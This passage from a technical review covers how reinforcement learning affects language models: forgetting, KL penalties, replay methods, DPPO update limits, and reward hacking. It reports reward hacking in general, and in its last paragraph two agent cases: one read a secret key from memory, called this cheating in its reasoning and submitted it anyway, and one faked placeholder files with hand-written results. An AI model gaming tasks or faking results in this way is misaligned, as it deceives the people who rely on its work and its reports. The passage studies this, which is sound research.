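Reinforcement learning caused forgetting here, though less than SFT did at every model size. The same pattern appeared on 11 outside benchmarks, where the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5% before training, 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after SFT.

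Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the KL penalty reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, although they conclude that it reduced learning without mitigating forgetting. With the penalty, the later drop in accuracy shrank from 10.9 to 6.5 points at 4 billion parameters and from 11.6 to 6.5 at 2 billion. The larger model initially learned only 0.7 points less with the penalty, and its final accuracy was 3.7 points higher. The smaller model learned 7.1 points less and ended 2.0 points lower, and its drop may have shrunk partly because it had learned less to begin with. They tested only one coefficient, so a different one might have balanced learning and forgetting better.

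### A bound on old-task loss

The researchers also show which divergence would guarantee that the policy keeps its performance on an old task. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy at the end of that task and $\pi$ the policy after later training. If rewards on the old task vary by at most $B$ and responses have at most $H$ tokens, then

$$\big|J_{\mathrm{old}}(\tilde\pi)-J_{\mathrm{old}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)}$$

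Here $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token, measured on old-task prompts and on responses that the old policy writes to them.

The proof has three steps. First, the average reward can change by at most $B$ times the total variation between the two policies' distributions over responses. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Third, the KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of its tokens' divergences, or $H$ times their average. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound also holds with the policies swapped, provided the responses are sampled from the new policy. The prompts must come from the old task in either case.

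When the reward is 0 or 1, $B=1$. With 100 tokens and an average of 0.0002 nats per token, the bound is $\sqrt{50\times0.0002}=0.10$, so accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. With 1,000 tokens at 0.001 nats per token, the bound is $\sqrt{500\times0.001}=0.71$, which allows a policy that was right 70% of the time to fall to 0%. At 2,048 tokens, the longest response allowed in the MRCL training runs, guaranteeing a drop of at most 10 points would require an average below 0.00001 nats per token.

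The bound gives only the largest possible loss. A policy could reword all its old answers, producing a large divergence, and still get every one right. Small divergence on old inputs is therefore sufficient to prevent forgetting but not necessary, and for long responses it must be very small for the guarantee to be useful.

### Protecting the weights that moved

A developer who no longer has the old data cannot measure that divergence. CPO, short for Continual Policy Optimization, restricts the weights instead. For a small change $\delta_k$ in each weight, and ignoring interactions between weights, the divergence on the old task is approximately

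$$\frac12\sum_k F_k\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $F_k$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old policy's outputs are to weight $k$. Estimating $F_k$ also requires old data, so CPO uses the distance that each weight moved while the model learned the old task as a rough substitute. The method works as follows:

1. The first task has no penalty. Afterwards, CPO marks the weights that moved most in each weight matrix, which are the top 2.5% in the two larger models and the top 10% in the smallest.
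2. On the next task, it adds $\lambda$ times the average absolute change in the marked weights to the training loss, with $\lambda=100$.
3. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most during that task as well, and measures later changes from their latest values.

The derivation that justifies using movement assumes plain gradient descent, where a weight with larger gradients moves further. The experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each weight's updates according to its recent gradients. This weakens the connection, so the experimental results matter more here than the derivation. Without protection, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 55.9%. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, and protecting those that had moved most gave 67.3%, so movement identifies weights worth protecting.

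Replacing the absolute change with a squared change reduced the result to 57.4%, even though the approximation above is a sum of squares. A squared penalty barely pulls on a weight that has moved only slightly. Luo and colleagues suggest that the squared penalty let small changes accumulate across many protected weights, while the absolute penalty kept most of those weights near their previous values.

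CPO builds on GSPO, but its advantage over GSPO was uneven. At 4 billion parameters, more than half of the gain came from the route task. In the 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy still fell by 11.5 points after learning. The average over the outside benchmarks rose from 59.5% before training to 64.3%, but accuracy on RealworldQA, a test about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. One possible reason is that CPO protects weights that moved during the new tasks, which may not be the weights that matter for abilities from pretraining.

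### Sequences of related tasks

Sequential training does not always cause this much forgetting. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built five sequences with 30 tasks in all. One contains ten algorithmic problems, such as decoding ciphers and measuring water with jugs. When they trained a model on each sequence with no added protection against forgetting, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by only 2.47 percentage points on average. Final performance was still only 88% of that reached by training on all the tasks mixed together for the same number of updates.

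They explain the modest forgetting by comparing gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the average reward on task $i$, a small step of size $\eta$ along task $k$'s gradient changes performance on task $i$ by about

$$\eta\; g_i\cdot g_k$$

A positive product means that training on one task also helps the other. On the ten algorithmic tasks, 82.2% of pairs had gradients pointing in broadly the same direction. Accuracy on the jug problems rose while the model trained on later tasks.

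The researchers then added various methods and measured how each changed final accuracy. The table splits each change, in percentage points, into effects before, during and after a task's own training stage.

| Method | Before its own stage | During its own stage | After its own stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty towards the policy from before the stage | +0.6 | −5.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 |
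| EWC | −1.7 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| Replay of earlier prompts | +2.4 | +4.9 | −0.9 | +6.4 |

The KL penalty on the new task's prompts more than offset the original forgetting, but it reduced learning by almost as much. Some of the later gain may also have come from tasks that the penalised policy had not fully learned in their own stage and then improved on while training on related tasks.

Two differences could explain why forgetting was milder here than on MRCL. The tasks within each sequence are very similar, and *RL Forgets!* expects KL on the new task to be informative about old tasks when they are similar. Training was also shorter, at 50 to 125 updates per task compared with 300 to 600 on MRCL, so the policy had less opportunity to drift. Nobody has varied these two factors separately.

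### Replaying old data

A more direct way to close the gap is to include old inputs in the new training, an idea with a long history in machine learning. The pretraining text that InstructGPT's developers mixed into RLHF in 2022 entered the objective alongside the reward and the KL penalty:

$$\text{RLHF objective}\;+\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

Maximising the second term minimises the forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy, so it restricts the policy on inputs that the RLHF prompts do not cover. A larger KL coefficient would not have done this, because it would only have strengthened the penalty on the RLHF prompts. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the term's purpose as reducing drift compared with a KL penalty alone.

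Phan and colleagues looked for lost abilities in open models that other developers had trained to reason about images. On LISA, which tests whether a model can mark the part of an image that fits a description, the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.1. Two reasoning models derived from it, Vision-R1-7B and OpenVLThinker-7B, scored 47.3 and 42.7, while a third, VLAA-Thinker-7B, scored 63.1. These models went through different and sometimes complex training pipelines, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the drops. Answer format may also explain some low scores. Vision-R1-7B scored zero on a diagram test where the base model scored 67.6, and this looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge.

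The researchers therefore trained the base model themselves, first on reasoning problems alone and then with added data on locating objects and reading text in images. Only the version labelled "replay and KL" had a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. The table shows four of the nine tests.

| Test | Base model | Reasoning only | Replay | Replay and KL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (marking image regions) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
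| MMMU-Pro (questions across many subjects) | 25.6 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.6 | 39.7 |

Training on reasoning alone improved seven of the nine scores, so the loss was limited to at most two. Replay restored the LISA score. Adding the KL penalty to replay slightly lowered eight of the nine scores and improved only text reading. No run used the KL penalty without replay, so the experiment cannot show how much forgetting the penalty alone would have prevented.

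RECAP, their full method, also adjusts how much each training objective counts. For each one, it divides the average loss over an earlier window of steps by the average over the latest window, giving a measure of progress $c$. It then adds a measure of instability $i$, the spread of the loss relative to its size. The objective's weight is proportional to

$$e^{(c+i)/T},\qquad T=5.$$

The aim is to stop spending effort on objectives that the model has already mastered, such as using the right answer format.

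RECAP did better than ordinary replay on all nine tests, and better than reasoning-only training on eight. Why the reweighting helped so much is less clear. Late in training, $c$ was near 1 for both the format and reasoning objectives, while $i$ was near 0 for format and near 0.3 for reasoning. The reasoning objective's weight was therefore only $e^{0.3/5}$, or 1.06, times the format objective's. The weights probably differed more at the start of training, when some objectives improved much faster than others.

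Replay protects only the abilities that someone thought to include in the replayed data. For instance, the extra training data on locating objects were close to what LISA tests, so the recovery on LISA is little evidence about abilities that neither the reasoning problems nor the replayed data covered.

Replaying old prompts may not help unless the current policy writes new responses to them. *Beyond Forgetting* replaced some of the new prompts with earlier ones, favouring those the policy had sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and had the current policy respond to them again. On the algorithmic sequence, this raised final accuracy from 49.9% without replay to 63.3%, close to the 65.3% from training on all tasks together. When replay reused responses that an earlier policy had written, final accuracy was 47.5%, which was worse than no replay.

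### Problems lost within one training set

A model can also lose abilities within a single task while its average score rises. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, point out that RLVR maximises average reward over all problems, so training can lower accuracy on some problems if it raises accuracy more on others. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 30%. If training changes these rates to 100% and 0%, average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

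The loss becomes visible when the model gets several attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ succeeds at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With 16 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only one. In experiments on artificial algebra systems, Wang and colleagues report that training improved overall performance but made some problems harder for the model, including single-step ones.

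Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tracked this turnover while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with GRPO on reasoning problems. After roughly 100 steps, accuracy on a validation set levelled off, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, with new successes increasingly offsetting these losses.

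GRPO can allow this forgetting because it compares responses to the same prompt with each other. If the policy answers a problem correctly in every attempt, all the responses get the same reward and the problem contributes nothing to the reward gradient. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, and the reward doesn't correct the damage until the policy gets that problem wrong during training.

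A KL penalty towards the starting model would not prevent this forgetting, because it can protect only abilities that the starting model already had. Many of the problems that the policy could forget are ones it learned to solve during the run, and the penalty pulls it back towards a model that often could not solve them.

To measure losses during training, Qin and colleagues had the policy review problems it had once answered correctly in every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 such reviews (about 21%), it gave both right and wrong answers. This figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because with eight attempts per review, a policy with a constant 97% success rate would make at least one mistake in 22% of reviews. But the run already included regular reviews, so losses in training without them could be larger.

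A controlled comparison provides better evidence. Starting from the same checkpoint, the researchers reviewed the same mastered problems immediately in one run and after a delay in another. They then counted how many the policy still answered correctly in all 16 attempts. The immediate-review run retained more. Its lead, measured when the delayed run began its review, grew as the delay increased from 5 to 40 steps. Chance errors would affect both runs equally. However, the lead includes the benefit of extra practice, so it doesn't measure forgetting alone.

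Their remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered problems. Every five steps, it replaces up to 10% of the new problems in the batch with queued ones, and the current policy generates fresh responses to them. A problem leaves the queue if every response is correct and otherwise goes to the back for another review. Reviews make up only about 2% of training prompts.

Across eight benchmarks, the model averaged 57.9% before training, 60.3% after GRPO and 64.1% after GRPO with ReMind. Reviewing therefore added more than the original training had, which is surprising for so few prompts. Smaller and larger review budgets, from 1% to 10% of prompts, also beat ordinary GRPO, averaging at least 62.8%.

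## Training with limits on each update but no KL penalty

Many RLVR recipes now limit each update but have no KL penalty, so their results show what update limits can do alone. The limits make training more stable, but there is little evidence that they keep the true reward from falling.

### Why developers removed the penalty

In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and two universities trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, to solve competition mathematics with long chains of reasoning. They removed the KL penalty, which they considered unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting distribution as it learns to reason at length. A tight penalty could therefore hinder this learning, but their argument does not show that moving far is safe.

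They dealt with reward hacking separately. They wrote that reward models are prone to it, so they used a program that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They also rewrote the problems so that every answer was an integer, which is easier to check. They did not give the reliable checker as a reason for dropping the KL penalty, but it weakens the argument that the penalty is needed to prevent reward hacking.

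Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50% after five changes to the method. Removing the KL penalty was not one of the five, so these results do not show whether it helped.

DAPO kept PPO's clipping but raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. The researchers had found that the policy's responses quickly became too similar, and they thought the upper limit was the cause because it restricted increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it. A token at 0.9 is effectively unlimited, because its ceiling would be 1.08. The higher limit mainly changes how fast the policy can move. If every batch raised the rare token's probability exactly to the limit, it would pass 0.5 after 22 batches with the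 old limit and 16 with the new one.

Other developers have since dropped the penalty too. Lambert reports that the team behind GLM-5, an open model from 2026, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". He also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. His lecture does not compare training with and without the penalty for either family.

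Lambert describes a comparison of training with and without a KL penalty from a project he worked on. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained open Qwen models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, such as debugging a program or querying a database. According to Lambert, a small KL penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set the penalty's coefficient to zero. The revised paper lists that coefficient but does not include the comparison. The lower reward is hard to interpret because it came from automatic tests, and the policy could have passed fewer of them either because it learned less or because it exploited weak tests less often.

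Without a penalty, the distance from the starting model kept growing for Gao and colleagues, but it does not always do so. Lambert shows a public run that trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with GRPO and no KL penalty. Over about a million responses, the model's reward climbed while its KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

### Why update limits remain

Update limits rely on the policy being trained staying close to the one that generated the data. This is harder to ensure in large training systems, which often use one batch for several updates. Many also continue sampling while the weights change. In TMAX, for example, responses could come from weights up to four steps old.

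Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even when the weights are identical, the two programs give slightly different probabilities to the same token because of rounding and differences in implementation. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this training-inference mismatch and describe it as a major cause of unstable training.

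Small differences add up over long responses. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for a token differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. If these differences are independent, their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 1, so the programs' probabilities for the whole response would often differ by a factor of two or more.

Agents that use tools produce especially long responses because they alternate between issuing commands and reading the results. TMAX tasks typically took 25 to 30 such turns. Lambert says that training became less stable when episodes went beyond ten turns, but not when they had fewer than five. He concludes that the main cause of failure in this kind of training is now drift from the sampling policy, which a KL penalty does not measure, rather than drift from the starting model.

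Ivison and colleagues found that runs often collapsed after 300 updates, and they made three changes to prevent this. They computed the model's final layer, which produces the token probabilities, with 32-bit precision. This greatly reduced the largest disagreements between the two programs for Qwen 3.5, though the older Qwen 3 had no large disagreements to begin with. They also sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and improved the reliability of the isolated environments where the agent ran its commands. They were surprised that reducing noise from this infrastructure could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 updates or trained smoothly to 1,000.

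They also evaluated each run every 100 updates and kept the checkpoint with the best score on a separate benchmark, partly because some runs collapsed later in training. So the recipe relied on choosing when to stop as well as on limiting each update.

### How DPPO measures a change in the policy

The TMAX recipe limits updates with Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues developed as a replacement for PPO's clipping. Let $\mu$ be the policy that sampled the responses and $\pi$ the policy being trained. At a given point in the text, $s$, the total variation between their next-token distributions is

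$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\sum_a|\mu(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)|=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[\left|\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\right|\right]$$

PPO checks the quantity inside the expectation only for the token that $\mu$ sampled, so its measure of how much the distribution changed can be very misleading. Suppose training raises a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and shrinks all the others in proportion. The total variation is 0.0099. If the sampled token is the rare one, its ratio differs from 1 by 99, and PPO treats the change as very large. If it is any other token, the ratio differs from 1 by only 0.0099, although the change in the distribution is the same.

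DPPO instead uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, $D=|\mu-\pi|$. This is the total variation that remains after merging all other tokens into one. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the contrast as a limit on absolute rather than relative change. Each training step works as follows:

1. The sampling program writes several responses to each prompt and records the probability $\mu$ of every token.
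2. The scorer rates the responses, and the algorithm calculates each one's advantage.
3. The training program calculates the current probability $\pi$ of each token, and from it the ratio $\pi/\mu$ and the change $D$.
4. If $D$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the update would move $\pi$ further from $\mu$, the algorithm ignores that token's gradient.
5. The other tokens contribute their ratio times their advantage to the objective, as in PPO without clipping.

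The next table applies both rules to an example from the paper. Training raises the probability of the rare token because it is in a good response, and lowers the probability of the common token because it is in a bad one.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled, $\mu$ | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Current probability, $\pi$ | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio, $\pi/\mu$ | 100 | 0.81 |
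| PPO, allowed range 0.8 to 1.2 | blocks further increase | allows further decrease |
| Absolute change, $D$ | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| DPPO, $\delta=0.15$ | allows further increase | blocks further decrease |

PPO stops the update that has moved about 1% of the probability and allows the one that has moved 19%. DPPO's result depends on its threshold. Most of the larger experiments by Qi and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.2, which would also allow the common token's probability to fall a little further. A second version of DPPO uses KL divergence between the same merged distributions, with a threshold of 0.05 nats. The common token's change is 0.18 nats, so that version would block it.

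Merging the other tokens can hide a large change. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.5 while the other 0.5 moves from one alternative token to another, $D$ is zero but the total variation is 0.5. Qi and colleagues also tested a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately. It performed about as well as the simpler version, which suggests the hidden changes did little harm in their runs.

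### Stable training and old abilities

Qi and colleagues tested whether update limits were necessary by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems. They chose problems the starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on updates improved at first and then collapsed, despite a very low learning rate, while DPPO reached nearly perfect accuracy. This is good evidence that an update limit can prevent a sudden loss of existing ability. However, the test covered only the training problems, so it provides little evidence about unrelated skills.

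The limit had to apply to the distance from the policy that sampled the responses. Some systems instead recalculate the old policy's probabilities with the training program and measure changes from those. This leaves out the mismatch between the training program and the program that sampled the responses. When Qi and colleagues changed DPPO in this way, a previously stable run collapsed.

The researchers traced the instability to a small number of updates. Starting from a method with no limit, they blocked updates only to tokens that were in below-average responses and had already fallen in probability by at least 0.5. This was enough to stabilise training, although such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. Blocking them only after a fall of 0.8 was not enough. The researchers suggest that strongly penalising a token the model considers likely may corrupt the model's internal knowledge,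 but they did not test this by measuring knowledge outside the training task.

TMAX tested its 9-billion-parameter model on other tasks before and after training. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 46.2% to 55.3%, and its score on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 rose from 72.2% to 93.3%. Neither result shows forgetting, but the model had a terminal in both tests, and part of the mathematical gain came from learning to use it on geometry problems. These scores are therefore weak evidence about abilities that do not involve a terminal. Ivison and colleagues also did not test how a different update limit would affect the scores.

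*RL Forgets!*, described in the previous section, compared different forms of the limit and measured performance on old tasks. GSPO, which clips the ratio for a whole response, learned the new tasks better on average than GRPO, but its accuracy later fell by 3 to 4 points more than GRPO's at all three model sizes. An update limit that improves learning does not necessarily reduce forgetting, and the model may forget more because it has learned more. The experiment did not compare tighter and looser versions of the same limit, so it cannot show whether smaller updates would have reduced forgetting.

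### Stable training on a flawed reward

The theory behind update limits concerns the reward used in training. Qi and colleagues derived a version of the TRPO bound for language models:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L_\mu(\pi)-4R_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $L_\mu$ is the gain predicted from the old policy's data, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. If the reward comes from a flawed reward model, the bound can guarantee only that that model's score will rise.

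One of their experiments shows the difference between stability and protection. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using either GRPO or DPPO. DPPO raised the proxy reward much faster, reaching 51.3 at step 150 and 70.3 at step 450, compared with 36.7 and 45.2 for GRPO. They measured response quality with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers to general instructions. By step 150, the win rate, corrected for response length, had risen from 59.4% before training to 80.9% with DPPO and 77.1% with GRPO.

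Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, so they reported the results from step 150. The better update limit made training more efficient but did not remove the need to stop early. Qi and colleagues give no scores for the later checkpoints, so it is unclear whether DPPO's responses got worse sooner than GRPO's, or by how much.

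An older study, *ODIN* (2024), varied PPO's clipping range and measured one common form of reward hacking, writing longer answers that are no better. The researchers trained policies with many combinations of settings and used a language model as a judge to compare their answers with the starting model's. For each setting, they plotted the best score achieved at each average response length. This is fairer than comparing final scores alone, because the judge may be biased toward longer answers.

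A narrower clipping range improved the best scores by about 2.5 points, meaning that wins minus losses rose by 2.5% of all comparisons. If there were no ties, the win rate rose by 1.25 percentage points. When the reward was also capped, the effect of the clipping range no longer followed a simple pattern. A larger KL coefficient prevented excessive length but lowered the scores by keeping the policy close to its starting model. The KL coefficient made little difference when the reward was capped.

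The researchers also expected that training on responses from a slightly older policy would reduce hacking, because the older policy should be less likely to write hacked responses. They varied the share of these responses from 0% to 87.5%. Larger shares tended to produce longer answers, and scores near the original length were lower than with fully fresh data. In these tests, collecting new responses for every update, which leaves clipping with no effect, worked better than reusing old ones and relying on clipping to keep the updates safe.

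Changing the reward model helped more than tuning any of these settings. The researchers trained a reward model with two outputs, one that followed response length and one that was as unrelated to length as possible, and used only the second for reinforcement learning. This led to better scores at a given length than the original reward model did, even after more extensive tuning.

Other evidence that update limits reduce reward hacking is indirect. It includes a remark about PPO that Gao and colleagues don't explain, and the effect of step size in Li and colleagues' multiplication task.

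In TMAX, too, better rewards helped while the update limit stayed the same. A language model reviewed the original 14,601 tasks and judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to ensure a correct solution and another 10.9% revealed the answer. Ivison and colleagues had the same model repair most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. Training on the repaired set raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 27.3% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the second gain could be noise. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped because they gave the trained model fewer opportunities to learn shortcuts.

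The final model still took some shortcuts. Ivison and colleagues briefly checked its work on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found two clear cases. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it read the key from the program's memory instead. It described this as cheating in its written reasoning but submitted the solution anyway. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The researchers do not report a similar check of the starting model, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused this behaviour or the model already had it.
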